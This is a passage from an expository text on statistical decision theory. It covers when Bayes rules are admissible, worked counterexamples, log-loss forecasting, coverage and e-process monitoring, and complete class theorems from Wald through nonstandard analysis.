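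Choosing each label separately can produce an impossible combination. If 110, 101 and 011 each have probability 1/3, every label is 1 with probability 2/3. The answer with the fewest expected errors is then 111, which has probability zero. It always contains one error, while each possible combination contains 4/3 errors on average.

This conflict is well known in hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of unobserved states, each dependent on the one before, with an observation for each state. Biologists use them to divide a genome into genes and other regions. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable whole sequence. Posterior decoding picks the most probable state at each position. Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, report a biological example with only six hidden states in which posterior decoding gave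 an impossible sequence and the accuracy of the two methods differed by more than 13%.

The two methods can also give nearly the same sequence. Bæk, Coll Macià and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models*, applied both to the yearly numbers of major earthquakes from 1900 to 2006. Their model has a quiet state and an active state, averaging 15.4 and 26.0 earthquakes a year. The methods disagree only about 1918 and 1973. Bæk and colleagues also use a hybrid that gives weight α to the log-probability of the whole sequence and 1 − α to the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual states. For α between 0.11 and 0.52, its sequence differs from both of the others.

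They suggest choosing α from a plot of accuracy against log-probability, at the point where a 45-degree line meets the curve. But the two axes have different units, and rescaling either one changes the choice. A better basis for choosing α is knowing whether a few wrong positions or an implausible sequence would do more harm.

Under either loss, the optimal answer can be atypical. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, and guessing each toss separately gives the same sequence. A typical sequence, however, has about 60 heads. Someone who wants to know the number of heads should therefore estimate that number directly.

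For structured answers, the loss can also reflect how the result will be used. *Optimal Bayesian estimators for latent variable cluster models* finds 0–1 loss unappealing for dividing items into groups, because misplacing one item has the same loss as getting the whole division wrong. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* starts from Hamming loss and allows different weights for false positives and false negatives. The threshold set by these weights then applies to each label separately. If the loss from missing a condition is three times the loss from reporting one that is absent, the threshold is ¼. The doctor should then report both conditions, since their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3, are above the threshold.

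## Why Bayes rules are usually admissible

A Bayes rule has the lowest integrated risk under its prior. Usually no other rule dominates it, which matters even to a frequentist who rejects the prior.

Suppose that δ is a Bayes rule for the prior π, that the Bayes risk is finite, and that δ′ dominates δ. Then R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) at every θ, and averaging both sides over the prior gives

r(π, δ′) ≤ r(π, δ).

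No rule has a lower integrated risk than δ, so the two sides are equal and δ′ is also a Bayes rule. This is not yet a contradiction, because the integrated risks can be equal if the values of θ where δ′ has lower risk have prior probability zero. To prove that δ is admissible, we need a further condition that rules this out.

### Three ways to complete the proof

δ is admissible if it is the only Bayes rule for π, because any rule δ′ that dominated it would also be a Bayes rule. "Only" means here that any other Bayes rule takes the same action as δ with probability one at every θ, and so has the same risk function. Hoff shows that this holds when the Bayes risk is finite, the loss is strictly convex, and any set of data with probability zero under the prior predictive distribution also has probability zero at every θ. Strict convexity leaves at most one best action for each x, so two Bayes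 rules can differ only on a set of data with prior predictive probability zero. By the third condition, that set also has probability zero at every θ.

In the normal example, every θ gives positive density to every observation, so every observation has positive marginal density under any prior. X/2 is therefore admissible under squared error. For the same reason, the estimator that always equals 3 is admissible, since it is the Bayes estimator for a prior with all its mass on θ = 3.

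If there are finitely many states and all have positive prior probability, a Bayes rule δ is admissible even if it is not unique. Its integrated risk is the sum Σ π(θ)R(θ, δ), so a rule with lower risk in one state and no higher risk in any other would have a lower integrated risk. With 20% bad batches, the Bayes rule "hold if flagged" has an integrated risk of 0.36. A rule that cut the risk for bad batches from 1 to 0.9, without raising the risk for good ones, would have an integrated risk of 0.34. This is below the Bayes risk, so no such rule exists.

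The proof fails if a state has prior probability zero. Suppose a new test flags 90% of bad batches and never flags a good one, and the producer is certain every batch is good. "Always ship" and "hold if flagged" both have zero integrated risk, so both are Bayes rules. But if a batch is bad, their risks are 10 and 1, so "hold if flagged" dominates "always ship". With the original test, which flags 20% of good batches, "always ship" is the only Bayes rule if the producer is certain every batch is good, and it is admissible.

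When θ can be any number in an interval, a continuous prior gives each single value probability zero, so an improvement at only one value leaves the integrated risk unchanged. But if risk functions are continuous, a rule with lower risk than δ at θ0 also has lower risk throughout some interval around θ0. If the prior gives every such interval positive probability, the integrated risk falls, which contradicts the assumption that δ is Bayes. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, prove this for a closed and bounded set of parameters, but the argument also works on the whole real line.

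When estimating a binomial proportion θ under squared error, the risk function of any estimator is a polynomial in θ, so it is continuous. The uniform prior gives positive probability to every open subinterval of [0, 1], so its Bayes estimator, (X + 1)/(n + 2), is admissible. The continuity argument also applies to absolute error, which is convex but not strictly convex.

A Bayes estimator can be inadmissible when risk functions are discontinuous, as they can be under exact 0–1 loss. For a normal mean with a normal prior, every estimator has an integrated risk of 1 under this loss, so X is a Bayes estimator. Its risk is 1 at every θ, because X equals θ with probability zero. The constant estimator 0 dominates X, because its risk is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 everywhere else. Duanmu and Roy list conditions that rule out such jumps in risk, including a bounded loss that varies continuously with θ, uniformly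 over the actions.

The Bayes risk must also be finite. In the earlier example, where the unknown variance had an infinite prior mean, every estimator had infinite integrated risk. The sample average plus 1 therefore counts as a Bayes estimator, although the sample average dominates it. Improper priors often make the Bayes risk infinite too, so generalised Bayes rules need other proofs of admissibility.

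### A Bayes estimator that another estimator dominates

Hoff's example of a prior with half its mass on a success rate θ of 0 and half on a rate of 1 gives a counterexample with only three trials. One rule estimates θ as 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 1 after zero, one, two and three successes, respectively. Under this prior the trials either all fail or all succeed, and the rule estimates θ exactly in both cases. Its integrated risk under squared error is therefore zero, so it is a Bayes estimator.

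The estimates 0.9 after one success and 0.1 after two are plainly silly. Replacing both with 0.5 gives another Bayes estimator, and lowers the risk by

3θ(1 − θ)[0.56 − 1.6θ(1 − θ)].

Since θ(1 − θ) is at most ¼, the bracket is at least 0.16. The second estimator therefore has lower risk at every θ strictly between 0 and 1, and equal risk at θ = 0 and θ = 1. The table also includes the observed frequency, which is another Bayes estimator for this prior.

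| Estimates after 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes | Risk at θ = 0 | Risk at θ = 0.1 | Risk at θ = 0.2 | Risk at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.9, 0.1, 1 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.215 | 0.183 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.083 |

The three estimators differ only after one or two successes, which have probability zero under the prior but occur 75% of the time if θ is ½. The risk functions are continuous, but the prior assigns no probability to values between 0 and 1, so the continuity argument does not apply. The Bayes estimator is also not unique.

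The estimator that gives 0.5 after mixed results is still admissible. Any rule that dominated it would have zero risk at θ = 0 and θ = 1, so it would have to estimate 0 after no successes and 1 after three. To do as well at θ = ½, it would also have to estimate 0.5 after one or two successes, which makes it the same rule.

In *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure*, Hsuan (1979) proposed a systematic way to choose such estimates. The statistician takes several priors in order and uses each later one only for data to which all the earlier ones gave zero probability. Here a second prior with all its mass on ½ gives the estimate 0.5 after mixed results.

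A small change to the original prior also removes the problem. Suppose the statistician moves 1% of the prior mass to θ = ½, taking half from each end. One or two successes can then occur only if θ = ½, so the estimate after either is 0.5. The estimates after zero and three successes become about 0.001 and 0.999. Every possible result now has positive prior predictive probability, so the Bayes estimator is unique and admissible, even though the prior still gives no probability to most values of θ.

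### Forecasting under log loss

A Bayes rule can also dominate a familiar rule that seems reasonable. Suppose a forecaster sees n independent trials, each with success probability θ, where 0 < θ < 1, and then gives a probability p that the next trial will succeed. The log loss is −log p if the next trial succeeds and −log(1 − p) if it fails. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the trial succeeds and 2.30 if it fails, while a forecast of 0 has infinite loss if the trial succeeds.

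The obvious forecast, the observed frequency S/n, where S is the number of successes, has infinite risk at every θ strictly between 0 and 1. All n trials fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is positive for every n. If they do, the forecast is 0, and the next trial still succeeds with probability θ, which gives infinite loss.

Polson and Zantedeschi compare it with the Bayes forecast from a beta prior with both parameters equal to ½,

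(S + ½)/(n + 1).

After ten failures in ten trials, this forecast is about 0.045. It is never 0 or 1, so its risk is finite and it dominates the frequency forecast for every n. It is also admissible, because log loss is strictly convex and the prior gives every sequence of results positive probability. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) makes the same point about forecasts of a whole probability density, for which Bayes rules from proper priors are admissible under Kullback–Leibler loss.

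The infinite risk comes from datasets in which every trial has the same result, and these soon become very rare as the number of trials grows. When θ = 0.3, the probability that 50 trials all have the same result is about 2 in 100 million. Polson and Zantedeschi simulated 10,000 datasets with this θ, keeping the frequency forecast between 0.000001 and 0.999999 so that its losses stayed finite. With five trials, its average loss was 1.286, compared with 0.694 for the Bayes forecast. With ten trials, the averages were 0.757 and 0.658. With 50 trials, both were 0.621, close to the minimum of 0.611 for someone who knows θ. With this much data, the proof of domination has little practical importance unless θ is close to 0 or 1.

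The frequency forecast is also self-consistent: if its own probabilities are correct, its expected next value equals its current value. Suppose there have been 3 successes in 10 trials, so the forecast is 0.3. After another trial it will be 4/11 with probability 0.3 or 3/11 with probability 0.7, so its expected value is again 0.3. Polson and Zantedeschi use the example to show that this kind of self-consistency does not make a forecast admissible.

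The domination depends on excluding θ = 0 and θ = 1. If θ = 0, every trial fails, so the frequency forecast of 0 has no loss, while the Bayes forecast has a small one. If both endpoints are possible, a rule that dominated the frequency forecast would need zero risk at each of them. It would have to forecast 0 after n failures and 1 after n successes, which would give it infinite risk at every θ in between. So no rule dominates the frequency forecast on the full interval from 0 to 1, and the frequency forecast is admissible even though its risk is infinite almost everywhere.

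### What admissibility is worth

Like a constant estimator, a constant forecast can be admissible even though it ignores the data. Polson and Zantedeschi give the example of a forecaster who is certain that θ = 0.3 and forecasts 0.3 every time. If θ is 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.95 per trial, compared with 0.61 for someone who knows θ. More data do not reduce this gap, because the forecast stays at 0.3 whatever the results.

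*A Paradox in Admissibility* (Makani, 1977) gives two even stranger examples, one binomial and one normal. In each, X₁ and X₂ are independent observations with means θ₁ and θ₂, yet an admissible estimator of θ₁ depends only on X₂.

Conversely, an inadmissible rule may be very good. For a normal mean with variance 1, the estimator X + 0.01 has risk 1.0001 at every θ and is inadmissible because X has risk 1. The constant estimator 0 is admissible, but its risk is θ², which is 9 at θ = 3 and 100 at θ = 10. Few people would choose the constant over X + 0.01 unless they were already fairly sure θ was near zero. A rule is inadmissible whether the possible improvement is negligible or large.

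An admissible rule can also be worse than an inadmissible one, as Rougier points out. In the batch problem, "always ship" is admissible and "ship if flagged" is not. But if 60% of batches are bad, the integrated risk is 6 for "always ship" and 5.72 for "ship if flagged", so the inadmissible rule is better. Rougier also notes that some statisticians defend keeping a rule they know is inadmissible on the grounds that they don't know of any rule that dominates it.

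The usual estimate of a normal variance divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample average by n − 1, which makes it unbiased. Under squared error, dividing by n + 1 gives lower risk at every value of the mean and variance, so the usual estimate is inadmissible. With ten observations, the risk falls from 0.222σ⁴ to 0.182σ⁴, a reduction of 18%. The usual estimate is still in textbooks even though better rules are well known, and Arnold (2010), in *Admissible Estimation of a Multivariate Normal Mean*, asks why people continue to use it.

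One answer is that squared error may not describe their losses. Dividing by n + 1 makes the estimate about 18% too low on average when n = 10. The estimate can still do well under squared error because the loss from underestimating a variance is at most σ⁴, while the loss from overestimating it has no upper limit. An engineer who uses the variance to set a safety margin may reasonably fear underestimates more.

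Arnold also suggests that people who insist on unbiasedness act as if any bias carried an infinite penalty. But such a penalty depends on how the estimator behaves over all possible datasets, so it cannot be expressed by a loss L(θ, a) for a single estimate. These people object to judging an estimator by expected loss alone, and a different loss function would not answer that objection.

Complexity is another reason. Charles Stein showed in 1964 that the estimate with divisor n + 1 is itself inadmissible. One can improve on it by dividing the sum of squared deviations from any fixed number c by n + 2 and using the result whenever it is smaller than the n + 1 estimate. The resulting estimators are all inadmissible too. As Arnold observes, someone who wants to replace the textbook formula has many better options and little guidance on which to choose. A person with a prior for the mean and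 variance does not face this difficulty, because the prior and the loss determine the estimate.

### Admissibility, coverage and monitoring

Besides admissibility, users of a forecasting system may want each forecast to come with a prediction set that contains the next observation at least 90% of the time. They may also want a test that they can check after every new observation without raising its false alarm rate. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that none of these three properties implies either of the others.

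Conformal prediction is a method for achieving a target coverage. In one version, the statistician fits a model and then measures how badly it fits each of, say, 99 cases not used in the fitting. The prediction set for a new case contains every value that fits no worse than the 90th best of the 99. If the order of the cases carries no information and there are no ties, the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set therefore contains the true value 90% of the time, even if the model predicts poorly. This coverage is an average over cases, so it may be lower for some kinds of case than for others.

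Continuous monitoring requires a different kind of test, because repeating an ordinary test produces too many false alarms. Polson and Zantedeschi applied a 5% test at five points between 10 and 200 tosses in each of 10,000 simulated sequences of fair coin tosses. At least one test rejected fairness in 16.5% of the sequences.

They compared this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1, and after each toss the statistician multiplies it by the forecast probability of the result divided by its probability under the hypothesis. If the forecast for heads is 0.6 and the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, heads multiplies the evidence by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. These factors average 1 for a fair coin, so Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the evidence ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In the simulation, this test rejected fairness in 3.1%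 of the sequences.

Polson and Zantedeschi also require the prediction sets and the tests to be efficient, since a set that contains every possible value always has full coverage. Their prediction set must have the smallest expected size within a family of valid sets. For the tests, there must be no other valid e-process that is always at least as large as theirs and sometimes larger.

For each pair of properties, they construct a system with one but not the other. For example, one system combines an admissible Bayes forecast with an e-process that the statistician multiplies by an extra factor of 0.9 after every toss. The test remains valid but takes longer than necessary to detect an unfair coin. Another system combines efficient conformal sets with the frequency forecast, which is inadmissible under log loss when 0 < θ < 1.

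These examples are less surprising than the general statement of the result, because each system combines parts that someone could have chosen separately. A good forecast can't improve a wasteful test paired with it. Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that the separation "may appear definitional", but reply that all the parts use the same sequence of trials. The constant forecast of 0.3, from their extension of the result to long-run learning, is stronger evidence because it is a single forecast that is admissible and still fails to approach the lowest possible average loss.

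One system can combine an admissible forecast, prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, and a test with a controlled false alarm rate. A Bayes forecast from a prior whose support includes every θ can supply the probabilities for an efficient e-process, and the statistician can add conformal prediction sets. The prior makes the forecast admissible, but the coverage of the sets still depends on the ranking argument, and the test's false alarm rate still depends on Ville's inequality.

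## The converse: when every admissible rule is a Bayes rule

Bayes rules are admissible under mild conditions. The converse, that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, holds when there are finitely many states and all risks are finite. It can fail when there are infinitely many states, and statisticians have widened the notion of a prior in several ways to recover a version of the converse.

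### The risk set and a separating line

Each batch rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk for good batches on the horizontal axis and its risk for bad batches on the vertical axis. "Always ship" is at (0, 10), "hold if flagged" at (0.2, 1), "always hold" at (1, 0) and "ship if flagged" at (0.8, 9). Randomising among these rules gives all the points between them, so the set of achievable risks, called the risk set, is here a convex four-sided figure with these four points as corners.

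If a fraction p of batches are bad, a rule at the point (x, y) has integrated risk (1 − p)x + py. Points with the same integrated risk lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p, which gets steeper as p falls. The Bayes rule is at the point where this line first touches the risk set as it moves away from the origin.

The lower left edge of the risk set has two segments, one with slope −45 from "always ship" to "hold if flagged" and one with slope −1.25 from there to "always hold". The sliding line first touches the corner at "hold if flagged" when its slope is between these values, so this rule is Bayes for every p from 1/46 to 4/9, or about 2% to 44%. For smaller p the Bayes rule is "always ship", and for larger p it is "always hold". When p is exactly 4/9, the line lies along the lower segment, so every mixture of "hold if flagged" and "always hold" is a Bayes rule, including the coin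 toss.

The admissible rules are the points on these two segments, and each is Bayes for at least one p. The dominated rule, "ship if flagged", is at the upper right corner, where no such line touches first, so it is not Bayes for any p.

The same argument works for any finite number k of states. Let r be the risk point of an admissible rule, and let Q be the set of all points that are lower than r in every coordinate. Q is convex. It has no point in common with the risk set, because a rule with such a point would dominate the admissible one. The separating hyperplane theorem states that a flat surface can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. There are therefore weights w₁, …, w_k, not all zero, such that

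Σ w_j s_j ≥ Σ w_j q_j

for every s in the risk set and every q in Q. None of the weights can be negative. If w_j were negative, we could make q_j a huge negative number, and the right-hand side would exceed any limit. Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a prior. Since Q contains points as close to r as we like, we also have Σ w_j s_j ≥ Σ w_j r_j, so no rule has a lower integrated risk under this prior than the admissible rule.

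This result does not by itself make the Bayes rules a complete class, which would require every other rule to be dominated by some Bayes rule. Duanmu and Roy give an example with one state, where the action is any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss equals the action. Every action c is worse than c/2, so there are no admissible rules and no Bayes rules. "Every admissible rule is Bayes" is then true only because there are no admissible rules. Complete class theorems need a further condition, usually some form of compactness, to ensure that a sequence of ever better rules has a limit that is at least as good. The batch problem meets this condition because its risk set includes its boundary.

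### States with zero weight

If a prior gives every state positive weight, its Bayes rules are admissible. The converse is weaker because the prior for which an admissible rule is Bayes may give some states zero weight, as Polson and Zantedeschi also stress.

Suppose that θ is either 0 or 1, there are no data, and the loss is squared error. An estimate a has risk a² if θ = 0 and (1 − a)² if θ = 1. The estimate 0 is admissible, since any other estimate has positive risk at θ = 0. But if θ = 1 has prior probability p, the Bayes estimate is p, so 0 is the Bayes estimate only when the prior gives θ = 1 no weight.

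In the batch problem this does not happen. "Always ship" is Bayes for every p from 0 to 1/46. The risk set has a corner at this rule, so the vertical line that touches it there can tilt slightly without moving the point of contact. In the estimation example, the risk set has a curved edge that is vertical at the estimate 0, so any tilt moves the point of contact. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite a classical theorem that accounts for this difference. If there are finitely many states, and every rule is a mixture of finitely many basic rules, then each admissible rule is Bayes for some prior that gives every state positive probability.

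A Bayes rule for a prior that gives some states zero weight may also be inadmissible, as "always ship" was when the test never flagged a good batch. So with finitely many states, every Bayes rule for a prior that is positive everywhere is admissible, and every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The converse of each statement can fail.

### Infinitely many states

The converse can fail even in a simple problem, as in this version of an example from Duanmu and Roy. A single trial succeeds with probability θ, where 0 < θ ≤ 1, and we estimate θ under squared error. The estimator that always gives 0 has risk θ². An estimator that gives a > 0 after a failure has risk close to a² when θ is near 0, which is larger than θ². An estimator that gives 0 after a failure and b > 0 after a success has risk θ² + θb(b − 2θ), which is larger than θ² when θ < b/2. No estimator dominates the constant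 0, so it is admissible. But it is not a Bayes estimator, because θ is always positive and so its posterior mean is too.

The estimator X of a normal mean is another admissible rule that is not Bayes under squared error. It is unbiased, and an unbiased estimator can be Bayes under this loss only if the data determine θ exactly.

In both problems, the best candidate for a prior is not a valid one. For the single trial it would have to put all its mass at θ = 0, which is not a possible state, and for the normal mean it would have to spread evenly over an infinite line. Wald's theorem of 1947 avoids both difficulties by requiring the states to form a closed and bounded set in finite-dimensional Euclidean space. In Duanmu and Roy's summary, the theorem also requires the density f(x | θ) to be continuous in x and θ together, the loss to be continuous in θ, and every prior to have a unique Bayes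 rule. The set of actions must also be compact, in the sense that finitely many actions can approximate all the others to any accuracy, uniformly over the states. Under these conditions, every Bayes rule is admissible, and for any rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher at any θ. If θ = 0 is added to the single-trial problem, the constant 0 becomes the Bayes estimator for a prior with all its mass at 0.

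Theorems of this kind can show that an estimator is inadmissible without finding a better one. Suppose that X is normal with variance 1 and a mean known to lie between −1 and 1. An obvious estimator equals X when X is in this range and the nearer endpoint otherwise. The slope of the posterior mean as a function of x equals the posterior variance, so the posterior mean increases everywhere unless the prior puts all its mass on one point, in which case it is constant. The cut-off estimator increases between −1 and 1 and is flat outside, so it is not Bayes for any prior and must be inadmissible.

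The prior with half its mass at −1 and half at 1 gives an estimator that dominates the cut-off estimator. This estimator is the posterior mean, tanh(x), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Its risk is about 0.39 at θ = 0 and 0.45 at θ = 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.46 for the cut-off estimator.

### Limits of Bayes rules

Many standard problems, including the unrestricted normal mean, have no bound on θ. In 1949 Wald therefore studied rules that Bayes rules can approximate. Lucien Le Cam extended this work in 1955, and Lawrence Brown gave a modern version in 1986. Brown's theorem requires strictly positive densities and a closed, convex set of actions in finite-dimensional space. The loss must be lower semicontinuous and strictly convex in the action, and must grow without bound as the action goes to infinity. Under these conditions, every admissible rule δ has a sequence of priors, each on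 finitely many points, whose Bayes rules converge to δ(x) for almost every x.

In the single-trial example, a prior with all its mass at θ = 1/n gives the Bayes estimate 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. For a normal mean, X is the limit of the Bayes estimators for normal priors with increasingly large variances.

A limit of Bayes rules can be inadmissible. If θ has a normal prior with mean k² and variance k², the posterior mean is k²(x + 1)/(k² + 1), which tends to x + 1 as k grows. The estimator X + 1 has risk 2 at every θ, so it is dominated by X, which has risk 1. A statistician can therefore discard any rule that is not a limit of Bayes rules, but still needs a separate proof that a given limit is admissible.

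Wald also studied a stricter kind of approximation, now called extended Bayes. A rule is extended Bayes if, for every ε > 0, there is a prior under which its integrated risk is within ε of the minimum. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance k², the minimum is k²/(k² + 1), and the integrated risk of X exceeds it by 1/(k² + 1). This gap shrinks to 0 as k grows, so X is extended Bayes. X + 1 is not, because its integrated risk exceeds that of X by 1 under every prior.

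### Generalised Bayes rules

Working with a single prior is more convenient than working with a sequence. Jerome Sacks asked in 1963 whether one weighting of θ could replace the sequence if its total mass were allowed to be infinite. Such a weighting is an improper prior. A generalised Bayes rule chooses, for almost every x, the action a that minimises

∫ L(θ, a) f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where π is an improper prior. Sacks also required ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ to be finite, so that dividing by it gives a proper posterior. The definition uses posterior risk because integrated risk is often infinite under an improper prior. The estimator X, for example, has risk 1 at every θ, so its integral over a flat weighting of the whole line is infinite. Its posterior risk under the same weighting is 1 for every x, and no other estimate does better.

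An improper prior can arise as a limit of rescaled proper priors. The density of a normal prior with mean 0 and variance k² tends to zero at every θ as k grows. But multiplying a prior by a constant does not change its posterior. If we multiply each density by k√(2π), it tends to 1 at every θ, which is the flat weighting. Normal priors with mean k² and variance k², suitably rescaled, tend to the weighting exp(θ), whose generalised Bayes estimator is X + 1.

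*Admissible predictive density estimation* uses this idea to prove a complete class theorem for forecasting a normal observation under Kullback–Leibler loss. The proof takes an admissible forecast and a sequence of priors whose Bayes forecasts converge to it. It rescales each prior so that observations within distance 1 of the origin have a total predictive weight of 1. A subsequence of the rescaled priors then converges to a measure, possibly of infinite mass. The corresponding Bayes forecasts converge to the forecast that this measure produces, so that forecast must be the admissible one.

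For estimation, the main results concern exponential families, a class of models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. In one dimension, their densities are proportional to exp(xθ) once we divide by a factor that depends only on θ and choose a suitable base measure for x. Sacks proved that every admissible estimator is generalised Bayes in a one-dimensional case, and Brown extended such results in 1971. James Berger and C. Srinivasan treated exponential families with several parameters in 1978. Their loss must be continuous in θ and a together, strictly convex in a, and unbounded as a goes to infinity. Squared error meets all three conditions. (In these theorems, "generalised Bayes" also covers ordinary Bayes rules from proper priors.)

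The result shows that a common practice in applied work, reporting an effect as zero unless it is statistically significant, is inadmissible under squared error loss. For a normal observation X with variance 1, the practice gives an estimator that is 0 when |X| is below 1.96 and X otherwise. A posterior mean under any weighting rises with x, unless all the weight is on one point, so it cannot be flat over an interval and then jump. The estimator is therefore not generalised Bayes, and some other estimator has lower or equal risk at every θ.

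The estimator X + 1 is generalised Bayes but inadmissible, which again shows that the class is too large. Deciding which improper priors give admissible rules is harder, especially when there are several means to estimate.

### Finitely additive priors

Another approach keeps the total mass at 1 but drops the requirement that the prior be countably additive. Countable additivity means that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive prior has to satisfy this only for finitely many events.

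In the single-trial problem, such a prior can give probability 1 to every interval from 0 to ε, however small ε is, even though 0 itself is impossible. The integrated risk of the constant estimator 0 is the average of θ², which is less than ε² for every ε, so it is zero. No estimator can do better, so the constant 0 is a Bayes estimator under this prior.

David Heath and William Sudderth proved a general theorem in 1978 using extended admissibility, a weaker property than admissibility. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule has risk lower by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every θ. X + 0.01 is not extended admissible, because the risk of X is lower by 0.0001 everywhere. "Always ship" is extended admissible even when the test never flags a good batch, because no rule can improve on its zero risk for good batches.

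Heath and Sudderth found that every Bayes rule for a finitely additive prior is extended admissible. Conversely, if the loss is bounded and the set of rules is convex, every extended admissible rule is Bayes for a finitely additive prior. The theorem requires no continuity or compactness assumptions, but the bound on the loss excludes squared error on the whole real line. Under a finitely additive prior, the probability of an event can also lie outside the range of its conditional probabilities, even when the conditions cover every case.

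### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Duanmu and Roy remove the bound on the loss by enlarging the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that adds infinitesimals to the real numbers. A positive infinitesimal is smaller than every positive real number, and its reciprocal is infinite. Ordinary functions and sets extend to the larger system, and ordinary theorems carry over if we state them in a suitable form.

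Their main theorem is that a rule with finite risk at every θ is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior that may use these new numbers, its integrated risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest that any ordinary rule can achieve. The rules in the comparison are finite mixtures of non-randomised rules, and under a convex loss the non-randomised rules alone are enough. The theorem does not require compactness, continuity or even densities.

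The proof uses the separating-line argument again. The larger system contains a set that includes every ordinary state and to which theorems about finite sets carry over. Each rule has a risk point with one coordinate for each member of this set, and the separating hyperplane theorem gives the weights, some of which may be infinitesimal.

For the constant estimator 0 in the single-trial problem, a suitable prior puts all its mass on one infinitesimal value of θ, so the integrated risk is the square of an infinitesimal. For the estimator X of a normal mean, a normal prior with infinite standard deviation K is suitable, because the integrated risk of X exceeds the minimum by 1/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal.

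The theorem can also be used to show that, if the state space is compact and every risk function is continuous, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules under ordinary priors. Wald's version required further conditions on the loss and the model.

But extended admissibility is a low standard. The usual estimator of three or more normal means meets it, although Stein showed that another estimator dominates the usual one. Duanmu and colleagues later characterised admissibility itself. For a convex set of rules, a rule is admissible if and only if it minimises integrated risk among the ordinary rules under a prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. Here the rule must attain the minimum exactly.

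The earlier problem with θ equal to 0 or 1 shows how an infinitesimal weight replaces a zero weight. Give θ = 1 an infinitesimal probability p > 0. The integrated risk of an estimate a is then a² − 2pa + p. For any positive real number a, this is greater than p, the risk of the estimate 0, because a is greater than 2p. The estimate 0 is therefore the best real estimate under a prior that gives both states positive weight. The overall minimum is at a = p, which is not a real number.

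Duanmu and colleagues applied their approach to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines the averages of two normal samples that share a mean but have different unknown variances. It gives more weight to the sample that appears less variable. They proved that, for samples of equal size, it is admissible among weighted averages whose weights depend only on the two sample variances. They describe its admissibility among all estimators as an open question.

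These theorems show whether a suitable prior exists, but they seldom help find it. Wald's own theory had the same limitation. Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Towards Machine Wald*, quote Wolfowitz's warning that a statistician who tried to apply Wald's 1950 book to a specific problem was "likely to be disappointed", because simple descriptions of complete classes were known only in special cases.

### What Wald's theorem justifies

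Some Bayesians have concluded from the complete class theorems that anyone who avoids inadmissible rules is already acting as a Bayesian. The statistician George Barnard wrote in the 1950s that Wald had shown that, even if we disbelieve in a prior distribution, "we should none the less behave as if it did exist".

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. The proof constructs a prior from a loss function and an admissible rule without using the statistician's opinions about θ, so the prior need not describe those opinions. In Ritov's view, the result shows only that a computer program limited to Bayes procedures could still solve most statistical problems.

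The batch problem shows how the implied prior depends on the loss. A producer who uses "hold if flagged" has an implied prior probability of a bad batch between 1/46 and 4/9. If shipping a bad batch cost 1,000 instead of 10, the same rule would imply a probability between 1/4,501 and 1/126. The two ranges do not overlap, although the producer's opinion about the factory may be the same in both cases. This also follows from the exchange between loss and prior.

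The implied prior also depends on the procedure. The earlier example tested a normal mean of 0 against a mean of 2 at the 5% level. If both errors carry the same loss, the test with one observation is optimal for someone who gives a mean of 0 a prior probability of about 78%. With ten observations, that probability falls to about 0.007%. Both tests are admissible, but a person's prior belief about the mean should not depend on how many observations will be collected.

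A Bayesian can partly answer this, because admissibility becomes more demanding when someone makes several decisions about the same unknown. Suppose the producer sends half of each batch to a shop and half to a hospital. Holding either half of a good batch costs 1, and shipping half of a bad batch costs 10 if it goes to the shop and 1,000 if it goes to the hospital. Using "hold if flagged" for both halves gives a total risk of 0.4 for good batches and 101 for bad ones. The producer could instead always ship to the shop and, for the hospital, hold everything with probability 20% and use "hold if flagged" otherwise. This combination lowers both total risks, to 0.36 for good batches and 90 for bad ones.

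Each half of the original policy was admissible on its own, but no single prior made both halves optimal. When losses are summed and there are finitely many states, an admissible combination of rules must all be Bayes for the same prior. This limits the inconsistency that Ritov describes, but only for someone who wants to minimise the total loss. Ritov notes that practical Bayesians commonly use different priors to estimate different features of the same distribution, and the users of those estimates may have no common total to minimise. A shared prior also need not represent a belief, because its weights may partly reflect how much errors matter in each state.

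Reading the prior as a set of weights avoids the objection. By choosing "hold if flagged", the producer treats one unit of risk on bad batches as worth between 1/45 and 4/5 of a unit on good ones. This exchange rate can reasonably depend on the losses and the available rules. Wald's own use of priors fits this reading better than Barnard's. Owhadi and Scovel report that Wolfowitz thought readers had neglected Wald's first paper on decision theory partly because Wald did not make clear that Bayes solutions were "only a tool" in it.

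The drawback of this reading, as before, is that weights do not make the posterior a credible description of θ. Ritov likewise objects to posteriors from priors that nobody believes, except when every reasonable prior would give nearly the same posterior.

Savage's axioms of preference give a separate argument for using a prior. They apply to all of a person's choices at once, so they require the same prior for every decision about a given unknown, whereas Wald's theorem allows a different prior for each problem.

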